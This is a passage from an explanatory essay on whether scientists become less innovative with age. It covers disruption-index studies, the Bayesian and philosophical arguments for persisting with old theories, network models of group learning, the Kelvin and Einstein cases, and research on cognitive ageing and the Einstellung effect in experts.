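A paper with many foundational citations has usually started a line of research that others continued. One with many generalizing citations is often a tool, dataset or review that people in scattered fields use without caring about its history. Fang and Evans give an example from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. That paper cites layer normalization as a ready-made component, without needing to discuss where the technique came from.

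The disruption index treats that citation as a sign that layer normalization displaced earlier work. Fang and Evans found that 74% of the citations the index counts as disruptive are generalizing. A statistical report on cancer or an image-analysis program can therefore score very high without changing anyone's theory.

Important discoveries can get very low disruption scores. A 2017 paper reported gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars, which physicists had also observed with ordinary telescopes. It ranks in the bottom 1% for disruption among highly cited physics papers of its year, because 39% of the papers that cite it also cite the first detection of gravitational waves. Fang and Evans found that the median Nobel Prize-winning paper ranks only slightly above the middle of all papers. An influential 2019 study had placed the prize-winning papers' average score in the top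 2%, but a few extremely disruptive papers had pulled up that average.

Fang and Evans then repeated part of the ageing study with their own measures. Academic age had a strong negative association with generalizing work but a weak positive one with foundational work. Countries with more experienced scientists produced no less foundational research than countries with younger ones. This evidence suggests that much of the apparent loss of revolutionary work is a decline in papers that people cite in isolation.

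Most of this retest compares countries, however, so it does not show how a typical scientist's foundational work changes over a career. The result also changed when Fang and Evans allowed at least ten years for citations and scaled their measures in the same way as the disruption index. Foundational work then declined with academic age too, and disruption scores fell the most. The retest therefore weakens the claim that older scientists do less to change their fields but does not refute it.

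### Disruption that lasts

A paper may displace earlier work and then be displaced itself a few years later. A study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in October 2026 tried to distinguish brief from lasting disruption. Physics World's *Experienced scientists produce more persistently disruptive research, finds study* (2026) presented the study as a challenge to the idea that scientists become less innovative with age.

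The study covered about 206,000 researchers with careers longer than 40 years and more than 11 million of their papers, according to Wang (2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, a Chinese news report. The study's team, which included An Zeng of Beijing Normal University, used the disruption index to identify highly disruptive papers, then examined whether later research had displaced them. A paper is persistently disruptive if it displaced earlier work and has not been displaced itself.

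The chance of publishing a highly disruptive paper fell over a career, as Cui and colleagues also found. But the chance of publishing a persistently disruptive one rose from about 1% at the start to about 2.2% after 40 years.

Both can be true only if older scientists' disruptive papers are much more likely to last. If highly disruptive papers fell from 10% of a scientist's work to 5% (invented figures), the share of them that persisted would have risen from 10% (1 ÷ 10) to 44% (2.2 ÷ 5). On this account, young scientists make many attempts to replace established work, but most soon fade, while older scientists make fewer attempts and succeed more often.

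The scientists Wang quotes disagree about how far to accept this. Russell Funk, who helped devise the disruption index, thinks the study confirms that older scientists' disruptive contributions are more likely to last. Kenneth Huang warns against concluding that senior scientists are more innovative overall. Sam Arts points out that a paper can survive in the citation network without its ideas having lasting influence.

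Fame could produce the same result. The researchers suggest that senior scientists receive more citations, press coverage and funding, which may help their papers stay prominent. A young scientist's equally good paper might fade because fewer people noticed it. Balazs Aczel adds that young researchers with a disruptive idea may invite a senior colleague to sign the paper for strategic reasons, and author lists do not show whose idea it was.

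Comparisons of early and late papers may also be skewed because later research has had more time to displace the early ones. If a scientist published one paper in 1970 and another in 2010, later research had 52 years to displace the first by 2022 but only 12 to displace the second. The comparison is fair only if researchers follow every paper for the same number of years.

The study starts from the disruption index, so it also has the problem that Fang and Evans identified. A popular piece of software could count as persistently disruptive if scientists kept using it for decades. Still, the result shows that a falling disruption score does not necessarily mean that scientists stop producing important work late in life.

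### Scientists who keep changing fields

Averages across all scientists may hide some who avoid the decline. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Longevity of Innovation* whether scientists who keep entering new fields stay disruptive for longer. Lin and Wu also worked on the ageing study.

It would be unfair simply to count the fields a scientist has worked in, because anyone who publishes for longer will tend to accumulate more. Lin and colleagues instead measured how quickly the number of fields *F* grows with the number of papers *N*, using the approximate relationship:

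*F* ∝ *N*^β

The exponent β is high for scientists who keep moving into new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72, while the physicist Giovanni Abbiendi has a β of 0.23. When a scientist's number of papers doubles, their number of fields grows by about 65% with Simon's exponent (2^0.72) and about 17% with Abbiendi's (2^0.23).

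Lin and colleagues ranked 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years by β and divided them into four equal groups. They used ten years of citations to calculate the chance that a paper was among the 5% most disruptive. The quarter with the highest β, whom they call generalists, had a higher chance than the specialists in the bottom quarter at every career stage. Late in their careers, generalists were about as disruptive as specialists were at the beginning of theirs.

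According to the study's abstract, specialists account for the decline with age, but disruption fell in all four groups. Generalists started at a higher level and declined less. They also published considerably fewer papers a year throughout their careers, so despite their advantage per paper, they did not necessarily produce a larger number of disruptive papers.

Generalists relied less than specialists on what they had read when they were young, and the work they cited most often tended to come from later in their careers. Lin and colleagues think that each move to a new field makes an experienced scientist a beginner again and weakens the influence of their early training.

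That explanation is plausible, but β is measured over a whole career, including the late years whose disruption it is supposed to explain. Scientists who lose interest in new ideas at 50 will stop changing fields, which lowers their β and moves them closer to the specialists. The comparison would then show that people who stay curious also stay disruptive, but not whether changing fields kept them curious.

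The way the index works may also favour generalists. If a physicist publishes in economics, the paper's readers will not know the physics papers in its reference list and so will not cite them, which will make the paper score as disruptive. Fang and Evans's distinction between foundational and generalizing work could help to test this.

Lin and colleagues found that papers citing more fields were less likely to be highly disruptive, which counts against the simpler explanation that generalists do well because they combine knowledge from many fields. Among papers citing the same number of fields, teams made up entirely of generalists still did better than mixed teams or teams of specialists.

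The share of generalists among new scientists fell over the twentieth century in all ten disciplines that Lin and colleagues examined. Scientists also tend to resemble their doctoral advisers in how much they move between topics, so a field full of specialists may train more specialists.

### Results under other measures

Disruption falls with career age in several large samples, measured over citation periods of different lengths. All these studies use the same formula, however, so a separate dispute about that formula affects how to read them. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that the average disruption of new papers had dropped by around 90% between 1945 and 2010. Curry and Waltman describe the dispute that followed in *Disruption eruption* (2026). Vincent Holst and colleagues replied that most of the decline came from papers that automatically score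 1 because their references are missing from the database, as in the last row of the table of invented cases. Park and colleagues rejected this, and *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) lists many other studies that found a decline, some using modified versions of the index.

That dispute is about calendar time, but if scores fell for everyone, or if old records were missing references, that would also look like an effect of career age. Researchers can reduce the problem by excluding papers with no recorded references and ranking each paper only against others from the same year, as Fang and Evans did in their retest.

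Researchers have examined novelty less closely. Larrègue and Gingras set it aside to focus on disruption, and Fang and Evans did not retest how it changes with age. The claim that scientists make more unusual connections as they get older therefore depends mainly on Cui and colleagues' work.

The finding that scientists cite older work as their careers progress has the broadest support. In the 2022 preprint, the average reference age rose from eight years to twelve over a 40-year career, and the share of references at least ten years old rose from 25% to 40%. The pattern held in every discipline, in different historical periods and in a second database. References have been getting older across science, but these scientists' references aged faster than the average for all papers. However, the preprint found a steady rise from the start of a career, which conflicts with Gingras and colleagues'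 results for Quebec, where the rise began only at about age 40.

Measures that do not use citations show the same trend. Cui and colleagues tracked the topics of more than 566,000 scientists through their papers' keywords. As their careers went on, scientists repeated more of their topics from one year to the next, until the increase levelled off. Their papers also covered fewer of the most popular topics in their field.

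Working on unfashionable topics and citing old papers can both be good decisions. Mathematicians cite the oldest literature of any discipline in the preprint, nearly 13 years old on average, compared with about seven years for computer scientists. The average age of mathematicians' references also rises fastest over a career. The preprint's explanation is that methods of proof change slowly, so a mathematician's early reading remains useful for decades.

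## When keeping an old theory is reasonable

A mathematician who relies on decades-old methods may be making a sensible choice, and so may a scientist who is slow to accept a new theory. Someone who has seen the old theory succeed many times should need more evidence to give it up. The strength of this defence depends on where the scientist's confidence came from and how they treat the new evidence.

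### The Bayesian case

Bayes's rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. In terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the old theory is true ÷ its probability if the new theory is true)

Suppose a veteran considers the old theory 99 times as likely as its rival, while a newcomer considers the two equally likely. Both then learn of an experimental result that is 20 times as likely under the new theory as under the old one. The veteran's odds in favor of the old theory fall to 4.95 to 1, a probability of about 83%. The newcomer's fall to 1 to 20, or about 5%. They now disagree sharply, though both applied Bayes' rule correctly to the same result.

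More independent results of the same strength would bring them together:

| Results favouring the new theory | Veteran's confidence in the old theory | Newcomer's confidence in the old theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 50% |
| 1 | 83% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.01% |

The veteran stays about one and a half results behind the newcomer (log 99 ÷ log 20 ≈ 1.5). If the field produces one such result every two years, the veteran will change sides about three years after the newcomer. A historian would record that as an age difference in acceptance, although nobody in the example is entrenched.

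An obvious objection is that two well-informed scientists should not have such different odds. If the veteran's 99 to 1 comes from published experiments, the newcomer can read the same experiments and should start at 99 to 1 too. If it comes from habit, it is not evidence for the old theory.

This objection leaves out evidence that is real but hard to share. A veteran may have tried many ways to break the theory and never published the failures, or may know which instruments give false signals. Suppose that before a new result, the published evidence favours the old theory by 11 to 1, and the veteran's private experience multiplies this by 9. After the result, a newcomer who has read everything should give the old theory a 35% probability, while the veteran should give it 83%. But if the extra factor of 9 reflects only familiarity, the veteran should also be at 35%, and the difference of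 about 48 percentage points is entrenchment.

Veterans could pass on some private evidence by saying how confident they are. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated scientists choosing between the oxygen theory of combustion and its predecessor, which held that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. One group observed only the uptake of gas, for which the two theories made the same predictions, while the other observed changes in mass, for which the predictions differed. Both groups started with no preference. When they shared only their estimates under each theory, the gas group came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. However, a veteran whose confidence rests on habit could pass on that confidence in the same way.

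Real experience can also be misleading. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulations in which artificial scientists built theories and ran experiments, preferring experiments in areas where their theory already did well. The scientists consistently overestimated their own theories, especially when the problem was complex. A veteran may likewise have a long record of success partly because they asked questions that the theory could answer. The odds of 99 to 1 would then be too high even if every success was genuine.

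The calculation also assumes that both scientists agree on the strength of the new evidence. A veteran who suspects a contaminated sample might treat the result as favouring the new theory by only 2 to 1, and so remain 98% confident in the old one. Sometimes the veteran is right, but a scientist who looks for contamination only after unwelcome results can defend any theory indefinitely.

### Believing a theory and working on it

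Scientists can also have good reasons to work on a theory they think is probably false. For example, researchers in a field might give theory A an 80% chance of being true and theory B 20%, with ninety-nine of them working on A and nobody working on B. One more researcher would raise the chance of working out A, if it is true, by 0.1 percentage points, and the chance of working out B, if it is true, by 2 points. The expected gain is 0.08 points for A (0.8 × 0.1) and 0.4 points for B (0.2 × 2), so the newcomer should work on B while still believing A.

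Several philosophers have defended persistence as useful to inquiry. Kuhn wrote in 1959 of an "essential tension" between tradition and innovation. In a passage quoted on the website Art & Organism, he says that work within "a well-defined and deeply ingrained tradition" seems to produce more tradition-breaking discoveries than work without shared standards, because it directs sustained attention to the places where a theory is in trouble. On this view, a scientist's commitment to their first paradigm helps to expose its faults, though someone still has to recognise that a fault is serious. Kuhn thought that Copernicus saw evidence against Ptolemy's astronomy where most of Ptolemy's other successors saw puzzles to solve.

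The Austrian-born philosopher Paul Feyerabend proposed a principle of tenacity, which lets scientists keep a promising theory despite serious difficulties because they may overcome them later. He also demanded that scientists keep inventing rival theories. As Hallgren and colleagues explain, he thought that scientists can often see an accepted theory's failures only by comparing it with an incompatible alternative.

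One of Feyerabend's examples was Brownian motion, the constant jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. It conflicts with Planck's version of the second law of thermodynamics, which allowed no exceptions, but physicists could not show this until they had the rival theory that heat is the motion of atoms. Feyerabend's argument is therefore a much better defense of a stubborn veteran in a field with several competing theories than of a field where everyone is stubborn about the same theory.

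The philosopher Imre Lakatos tried to say when it is wrong to persist with a theory. He divided a research programme into a hard core of central claims, which its supporters protect, and a belt of supporting assumptions, which they adjust when predictions fail. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed there was another planet. They found Neptune in 1846, close to its calculated position. Lakatos called a programme progressive if such adjustments lead to successful new predictions, and degenerating if they only explain away failures.

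Astronomers did the same when Mercury strayed from its predicted path, proposing a planet called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. It was still reasonable to look for Vulcan in 1860, because the same approach had led to the discovery of Neptune.

Lakatos thought scientists could stay with a degenerating programme provided they admitted its poor record. Feyerabend replied that a standard with no time limit doesn't rule anything out. He was right about individual scientists, but a funder can still use the record to decide whether a programme should have fifty researchers or two. Lakatos himself thought funders could refuse to support a degenerating programme.

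### How quick agreement can mislead a group

These arguments assume that a field can lose a good theory by agreeing too soon. Zollman (2007) studied this possibility with a computer model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model with an example about doctors. An established drug works for 50% of patients. A new drug works for 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives their preferred drug to 1,000 patients, shares the results with the doctors they are connected to, and updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule.

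With such a small difference, luck matters a lot. A doctor who gives the new drug to 1,000 patients can expect 501 successes, but chance typically moves the total up or down by about 16. About 46% of the time, fewer than 500 patients recover and the better drug looks worse. If all the doctors see all the results, everyone may return to the old drug after an unlucky run. Then nobody tests the new one, so no further data can correct the mistake.

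If each doctor instead hears only from two neighbours in a ring, an unlucky run of results persuades just a few of them while others continue testing. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections were more likely to settle on the better option, but took longer.

In a later version of the model, Zollman found that stubbornness could have the same benefit. When the simulated scientists started with very strong beliefs, groups that shared everything did best, because nobody gave up too early and everyone eventually saw enough data. Scientists who were both stubborn and poorly informed often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

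These groups benefit from disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving a team's solutions work like this. These methods need not involve stubbornness. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, for example, groups whose members copied a randomly chosen better solution could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

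Zollman's historical example was research on stomach ulcers. A bacterium is their main cause, but in 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 people. In the usual account, the whole field dropped the bacterial theory for decades because of this one misleading study. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked 162 papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's report. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. The field had apparently abandoned the theory already, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example.

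The ulcer case illustrates the difference between believing a theory and working on it. In earlier research described in the 2021 paper, Šešelja and a colleague argued that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing in the 1950s. Palmer had used a stain that shows these bacteria poorly, and other scientists had already recommended a silver stain. A doctor at the time could have thought the theory unlikely and still wanted one laboratory to try the silver stain.

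### When stubbornness stops helping

The philosophers Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor added confirmation bias to the model, meaning a tendency to trust evidence that agrees with one's existing beliefs. In the version that Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, describe, agents always accept their own results but may ignore other people's. The rule is:

probability of accepting a result = λᵗ

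Here λ is how probable the agent thought that result was, and *t* is the strength of the bias. If an agent gave a result a 10% chance, the probability of accepting it is 100% when *t* is 0, 32% when *t* is 0.5 and 18% when *t* is 0.75. Groups with more bias agreed on the better option more often but took longer.

Some of this benefit may not come from bias. Even an agent who is certain that an option works half the time gives exactly 500 successes in 1,000 trials only a 2.5% chance. With *t* at 0.5, that agent would ignore this result 84% of the time, even though it matches the agent's belief as closely as possible. The agents therefore discard a lot of evidence on both sides, much as if they had fewer connections. However, Gabriel and O'Connor had earlier tried a rule under which agents considered only which option a result favoured, and biased groups did better there too.

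The benefit disappears if agents reject unlikely results outright instead of accepting them occasionally. In that version of the model, groups could split into permanent camps, because scientists who preferred the worse option never accepted the data that would have changed their minds. Bias also does more harm than good when a group has to decide soon.

Limiting communication gives little help with easy questions either. Rosenstock and colleagues varied the difficulty of Zollman's problem and measured the advantage of a ring, where each agent shares results with only two neighbors, over full sharing. In groups of ten, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new option worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups gained little from the ring even on the hardest version. With 100 agents, full sharing led to the right answer in 99.12% of runs, after an average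 of 20 rounds. The ring led to the right answer in every run but took an average of 1,977 rounds.

Stubbornness is therefore reasonable in these models mainly when a field is small, has little data, and has two theories that are hard to tell apart. The early years of a dispute may fit that description, but geology after the discoveries of 1966 and 1967 does not. Even in a hard case, a field has better remedies than ignoring evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest requiring more data before a field settles a question. Funders can also pay for work on several approaches, and new members can bring in different beliefs, as in James March's 1991 model of turnover in organisations.

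### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

Lord Kelvin, a leading nineteenth-century physicist, calculated how long the Earth had been cooling from a molten state. As a solid body loses heat, its cold outer layer thickens, and the temperature rises less steeply with depth. Kelvin therefore estimated the Earth's age from the measured rate of this rise. Geikie (1902) reports that the estimate Kelvin published in 1862 was between 20 million and 400 million years. The Earth is actually about 4.5 billion years old.

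Kelvin had good reasons for his confidence. His separate calculation for the Sun suggested it could not have shone for more than about 100 million years, which agreed with his figure for the Earth. Many of his opponents put no limit on the Earth's age. In *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, Burchfield (1975) gives Kelvin much of the credit for turning geology into a quantitative science, but also thinks he pushed geologists too far towards a short timescale.

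In 1894 Kelvin's former assistant John Perry found the weak assumption, which was that the Earth is a rigid solid through which heat moves only by conduction. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) explains Perry's alternative, in which the deep interior can flow, carrying heat upwards and keeping the outer layers warm for much longer. With a solid shell 50 kilometres thick over a flowing interior, the measured temperatures would fit any age up to two or three billion years. After failing to persuade Kelvin privately, Perry published his argument in *Nature* in 1895.

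Kelvin's reply, reprinted as Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, dealt with another of Perry's suggestions, that hot rock conducts heat better than cold rock. Kelvin tested slate and sandstone, cited another physicist's measurements, and concluded that hot rock probably conducts no better. This was a good answer to that point, but the reply did not discuss a flowing interior. Kelvin also used new data on the melting of rock to lower his estimate to about 24 million years, but he kept his model. In Hallgren and colleagues' simulation, scientists who could hold only one theory similarly adjusted their estimates without changing their explanation.

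Kelvin did have evidence that the Earth was rigid, because its response to the tides showed that the outer 1,500 kilometres were as stiff as steel. But tides act over hours, and Perry was writing about a billion years. Kelvin knew that a material can be stiff over short periods and still flow over long ones. He liked to demonstrate this with a layer of shoemaker's wax, which feels solid but lets bullets sink through it within a year. He used the wax to explain how the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light, could be stiff enough for light waves and still let the Earth pass through. But he did not apply the same idea to the Earth's interior, where it threatened another of his theories.

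Kelvin looks entrenched after 1895, though American Scientist allows that he may simply not have understood Perry's argument. Old age is a poor explanation. England, Molnar and Richter write in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* that Kelvin held to a low estimate for over 50 years, so he must have adopted it as a fairly young man. Younger scientists did not take up Perry's argument either.

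Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age would hardly have changed if he had known that radioactivity heats the Earth from within, though many people excuse his error on those grounds. In his model, only heat from the outer 100 kilometres or so could have reached the surface in 100 million years. Nuclear fusion, which was also unknown at the time, does explain his error about the Sun.

### Einstein and quantum mechanics

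Einstein helped found quantum theory, then spent decades opposing the majority view of it. At conferences in 1927 and 1930 he presented thought experiments meant to get around the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely certain pairs of quantities, such as position and momentum, can both be fixed. Bohr answered them, and Einstein stopped arguing that the theory was inconsistent. In 1931 he nominated Heisenberg and Schrödinger, two of its creators, for the Nobel Prize.

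Einstein later objected that quantum mechanics was incomplete. In 1935 he, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen described two particles that interact and then move far apart. By measuring one, a physicist can predict the result of the same measurement on the other. They argued that if the first measurement cannot affect the distant particle, that particle must have had a definite value all along, and quantum mechanics leaves that value out.

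No experiment at the time could show whether Einstein was right, so the evidence gave him no reason to become more or less confident. In 1964 John Bell proved that theories of the kind Einstein wanted limit how closely measurements on paired particles can match. In a common version of the test the limit is 2, while quantum mechanics allows about 2.83. Experiments from the 1970s onwards exceeded the limit, which showed that Einstein, who had died in 1955, was wrong. But he had given up the arguments that Bohr answered, and the one he kept led to the decisive test.

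Einstein's own research is harder to defend. For about thirty years he looked for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism and, he hoped, explain quantum effects as well. The search produced no successful new predictions, so by Lakatos's standard the programme was degenerating. But nearly all other physicists were working on quantum mechanics, so his choice kept only him and a few assistants from other work. He would have done much more harm if he had also decided what everyone else could work on.

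### Signs of entrenchment

The most useful sign that scientists are being reasonable in keeping an old theory is that they can say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Before an experiment, a veteran can state how likely each outcome is under each theory. It is acceptable for them to start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the old theory. But suppose they agree beforehand that a certain outcome would favour the new theory by 20 to 1, then call it 2 to 1 after it occurs. They are probably protecting the old theory, unless they have found a fault that they would also have looked for in a welcome result.

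Kelvin passes part of this test. In 1904 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, with Kelvin in the audience, credited him with limiting the Earth's age on the condition that nobody discovered a new source of heat. That condition did not cover the flaw Perry had found, because people can only name the weaknesses they have thought of. The test should therefore also consider how scientists respond to unexpected criticism. An entrenched scientist may answer the easier objections at length and leave the most damaging one unanswered, as Kelvin did.

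Someone who reasonably keeps an old theory should also lose some confidence in it when the evidence is unfavourable. After three independent results that each count 20 to 1 against the theory, the veteran in the example should be close to 1% confident in it. A veteran who still claims 99% either started with far higher odds than they admitted or is not updating. Someone who keeps working on the theory should be able to say, "This is probably wrong, but one laboratory should try it", and should not mind if their students work on the rival theory.

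A record of forecasts can show whether a scientist's past work is biasing their judgment of a theory, which a single case rarely can. A scientist who gives their theory's prediction an 80% chance in each of 20 independent experiments should be right about 16 times. If they are right only nine times, they are overconfident. Many people are overconfident even about subjects they have no stake in, so the scientist's record needs to be compared with forecasts by equally well-informed people who have never worked on the theory. If those people do clearly better, the scientist's past work is a likely cause of the difference.

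## What makes experienced researchers slower to change direction

A record of forecasts might show that a scientist's past work has biased them, but not how. Compared with a 30-year-old chemist, a 60-year-old has an older brain, thirty more years of practice, perhaps seven years left before retirement, a reputation, and an education that ended in the 1990s. Any of these differences could slow a change of direction, and they need different remedies.

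### Bodily ageing

Psychologists distinguish fluid abilities from crystallized ones. People use fluid abilities to solve unfamiliar problems, such as finding the rule behind a series of abstract shapes. Crystallized abilities, such as vocabulary, rest on what people already know. Processing speed and some kinds of memory decline with age, but according to National Geographic, vocabulary and long-term knowledge hold steady or improve. Spreng and Turner (2019) therefore call it inaccurate to equate cognitive ageing with decline.

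The age at which fluid abilities start to fall depends on how researchers measure them. Studies that compare people of different ages usually show a gradual fall from the twenties or thirties, but they exaggerate it if people born later do better on the tests for reasons other than age, such as longer schooling. Studies that follow the same people usually find little decline until about 60, the age that the neuroscientist Dilip Jeste gives in Nautilus' *Here's Where Our Minds Sharpen in Old Age* (2021). These studies can miss some of the decline because people improve with practice at the test. Karra Harrington and colleagues suggest in the Association for Psychological Science's *A Lifetime of Learning* that undetected Alzheimer's disease may also lower the average for older groups, making healthy people over 65 look worse than they are.

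Even on the more pessimistic curve, most scientists keep plenty of ability. If reasoning falls by 0.02 standard deviations a year from age 30, a scientist who starts two standard deviations above the average 30-year-old would still be 1.4 above it at 60. That scientist would go from being ahead of about 98% of 30-year-olds to being ahead of about 92%. The loss would matter more in competition with young scientists who are as able as the older one used to be.

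Declining fluid intelligence also explains entrenchment poorly. It should make all new material harder to learn, including results that support the old theory, but entrenched scientists resist new material selectively. The timing is also wrong. The work scientists cite starts to get older by the time they are about 40 at the latest, and the early supporters of plate tectonics were further into their careers than their colleagues, the opposite of what we would expect if declining ability caused the resistance.

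A change in how memory works might do more than a loss of ability to make experienced researchers slower to change direction. As people age, they gradually get worse at remembering specific details, such as where they parked the car, and rely more on general knowledge. Most neuroscientists have seen this shift away from episodic memory as the brain compensating for wear. In 2026, researchers at the University of Arizona proposed the adaptive aging hypothesis in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*. They argue that the shift continues normal development and call it "a genetically conserved, adaptive reorganization of memory systems".

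The Arizona researchers suggest that passing on knowledge becomes more important late in life than remembering daily details. Nield (2026), in *The Aging Brain Isn't Declining*, describes their evidence. The hippocampus, which handles episodic memory, uses a lot of energy, and some of the brain's wiring strengthens in old age. Children go through a similar shift in the opposite direction. Ageing rats rely more on what is familiar, and old female elephants retain social knowledge for their groups.

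They collected no new data and still need to follow people over time to look for the shift in individual brains. *Nonlinear Lifespan Trajectories of Memory and Fluid Reasoning* shows how misleading comparisons between age groups can be. Comparing people of different ages showed widespread differences in brain activity, including at the front of the brain. But when the same people returned for later scans, the age-related changes were almost entirely towards the back. The study measured activity during tasks and did not test the hypothesis directly.

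For science, the cause of the shift matters more than whether it is beneficial. If genes set its timing, the shift depends on the age of the body. But the Arizona researchers also point out that older people have far more information to organise, which would make the shift partly a result of experience. *Autobiographical event memory and aging*, an earlier review, attributes the move towards remembering the gist of events to experience and motivation as well as to decline.

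In related work, Brown, Gruijters and Kotz (2022) propose in *Prediction in the Aging Brain* that, with age, brains become better at predicting from existing knowledge relative to learning anew. A scientist with such a brain would make good use of an established theory but be slower to learn its replacement. However, none of these researchers tested scientists choosing between theories.

### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

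Practice can narrow a person's thinking within minutes, at any age. In the Einstellung effect (German for "mental set"), a solution someone already knows keeps them from seeing a better one.

The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. In a typical puzzle, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the solver has to end up with 100. The answer is to fill the largest jar, then pour out enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). Participants solved five puzzles with this method, then moved on to puzzles that also had a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3.

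More than 80% of Luchins's participants missed the shortcut. He then gave them a puzzle that only the shortcut could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the five practice puzzles.

The psychologists Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, repeated the test with strong chess players, because solving five puzzles does not make someone an expert. They used a position that could be won with the "smothered mate", a famous five-move sequence that chess teachers show to children, or with a less familiar sequence of only three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw a nearly identical position, with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position.

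| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the short win with the smothered mate available | Found it without the smothered mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | Not tested | 0% |

When a familiar win was also on the board, experts were about as good at finding the shorter one as players three standard deviations below them were without the distraction. A player that much weaker has almost no chance of beating them in a game. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* reports that when the psychologists told players the three-move win had been there all along, one replied, "No, it is impossible." Twelve other experts who saw both solutions guessed that 59%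 of Candidate Masters would find the short one, but none had.

The effect weakened as skill increased, and all the grandmasters found the short win. In Bilalić and colleagues' statistical model, each drop of 100 rating points (half a standard deviation) divided the odds of finding it by 3.67. The groups were small (the 18% of Masters were two people), but a second experiment with different positions and different strong players showed the same trend. Those players just had to find the best move, and a drop of 100 points divided their odds by 1.82.

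Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. The grandmasters found the three-move win after a median of 7 seconds, while the players who missed it gave up after 8 or 9, so the grandmasters did not succeed by looking for longer. The psychologists concluded that the best players knew the rarer pattern well enough for it to come to mind in those few seconds.

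*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes an eye-tracking experiment that showed what happened to the others. Candidate Masters said they were looking for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter win. Once they had the familiar idea in mind, it directed their attention to whatever fitted it, without their noticing. Even when the smothered mate was no longer possible, players who had seen it took 78 seconds on average to find the shorter win, compared with 37 seconds for a similar group who had not.

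Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 novices as they chose moves in positions that resembled a well-known checkmate. When the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, eight people in each group chose it. When it was a blunder, none of the experts chose it, and most novices avoided it too. On this evidence, experts are most at risk of missing a better approach while the old one still works fairly well. A scientist whose method still produces publishable results gets no sign that a better one exists, whereas geologists after 1966 had clear evidence against fixed continents.

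Old age doesn't explain these results, since Sheridan and Reingold's experts were 30 years old on average. The players also had no reputation at stake in the smothered mate, so the results are good evidence that expertise alone can keep people from seeing a better answer. The reassuring result for grandmasters may not apply to science, though, because they already knew the pattern of the three-move win. Scientists with decades of experience can't recall a new theory in the same way, because nobody has seen it before.

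### Whether expertise makes people inflexible

In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, the management researcher Dane (2010) defined "cognitive entrenchment" as a high level of stability in a person's schemas, the mental models that organise their knowledge of their field. A correct schema should be stable, but stability becomes a problem when a researcher keeps a schema that the evidence no longer supports.

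Earlier research had suggested that people lose flexibility as they gain expertise. Dane argued that they can avoid this loss, because it also depends on their working environment and where they direct their attention. An expert whose problems keep changing, or who pays attention to other fields, should lose less flexibility than one who spends thirty years on the same kind of problem.

The evidence for the trade-off is mixed. In one experiment, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and had experts and novices play against a computer. Deep changes caused more trouble for the experts than for the novices. Other psychologists found that bartenders and waitresses were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles that suggested misleading baseball answers.

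Bilalić and colleagues object that these people were working outside their expertise, since an expert at bridge is not an expert at bridge with different rules. That is a fair point about how to define expertise, but it makes the bridge experiment more relevant to scientific revolutions, which also change the rules. The experts lost only part of their advantage in the altered game and still beat the novices.

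Some experts also seem to recognise when their habits no longer suit a problem. Laureiro-Martínez and Brusoni (2021), in *Cognitive flexibility and adaptive decision-making*, studied expert decision makers in the laboratory and argue that flexible managers can switch from fast, habitual decisions to slower ones that explore alternatives. If so, people can set aside the habits that experience gives them, though they differ in how well they recognise when to do so.

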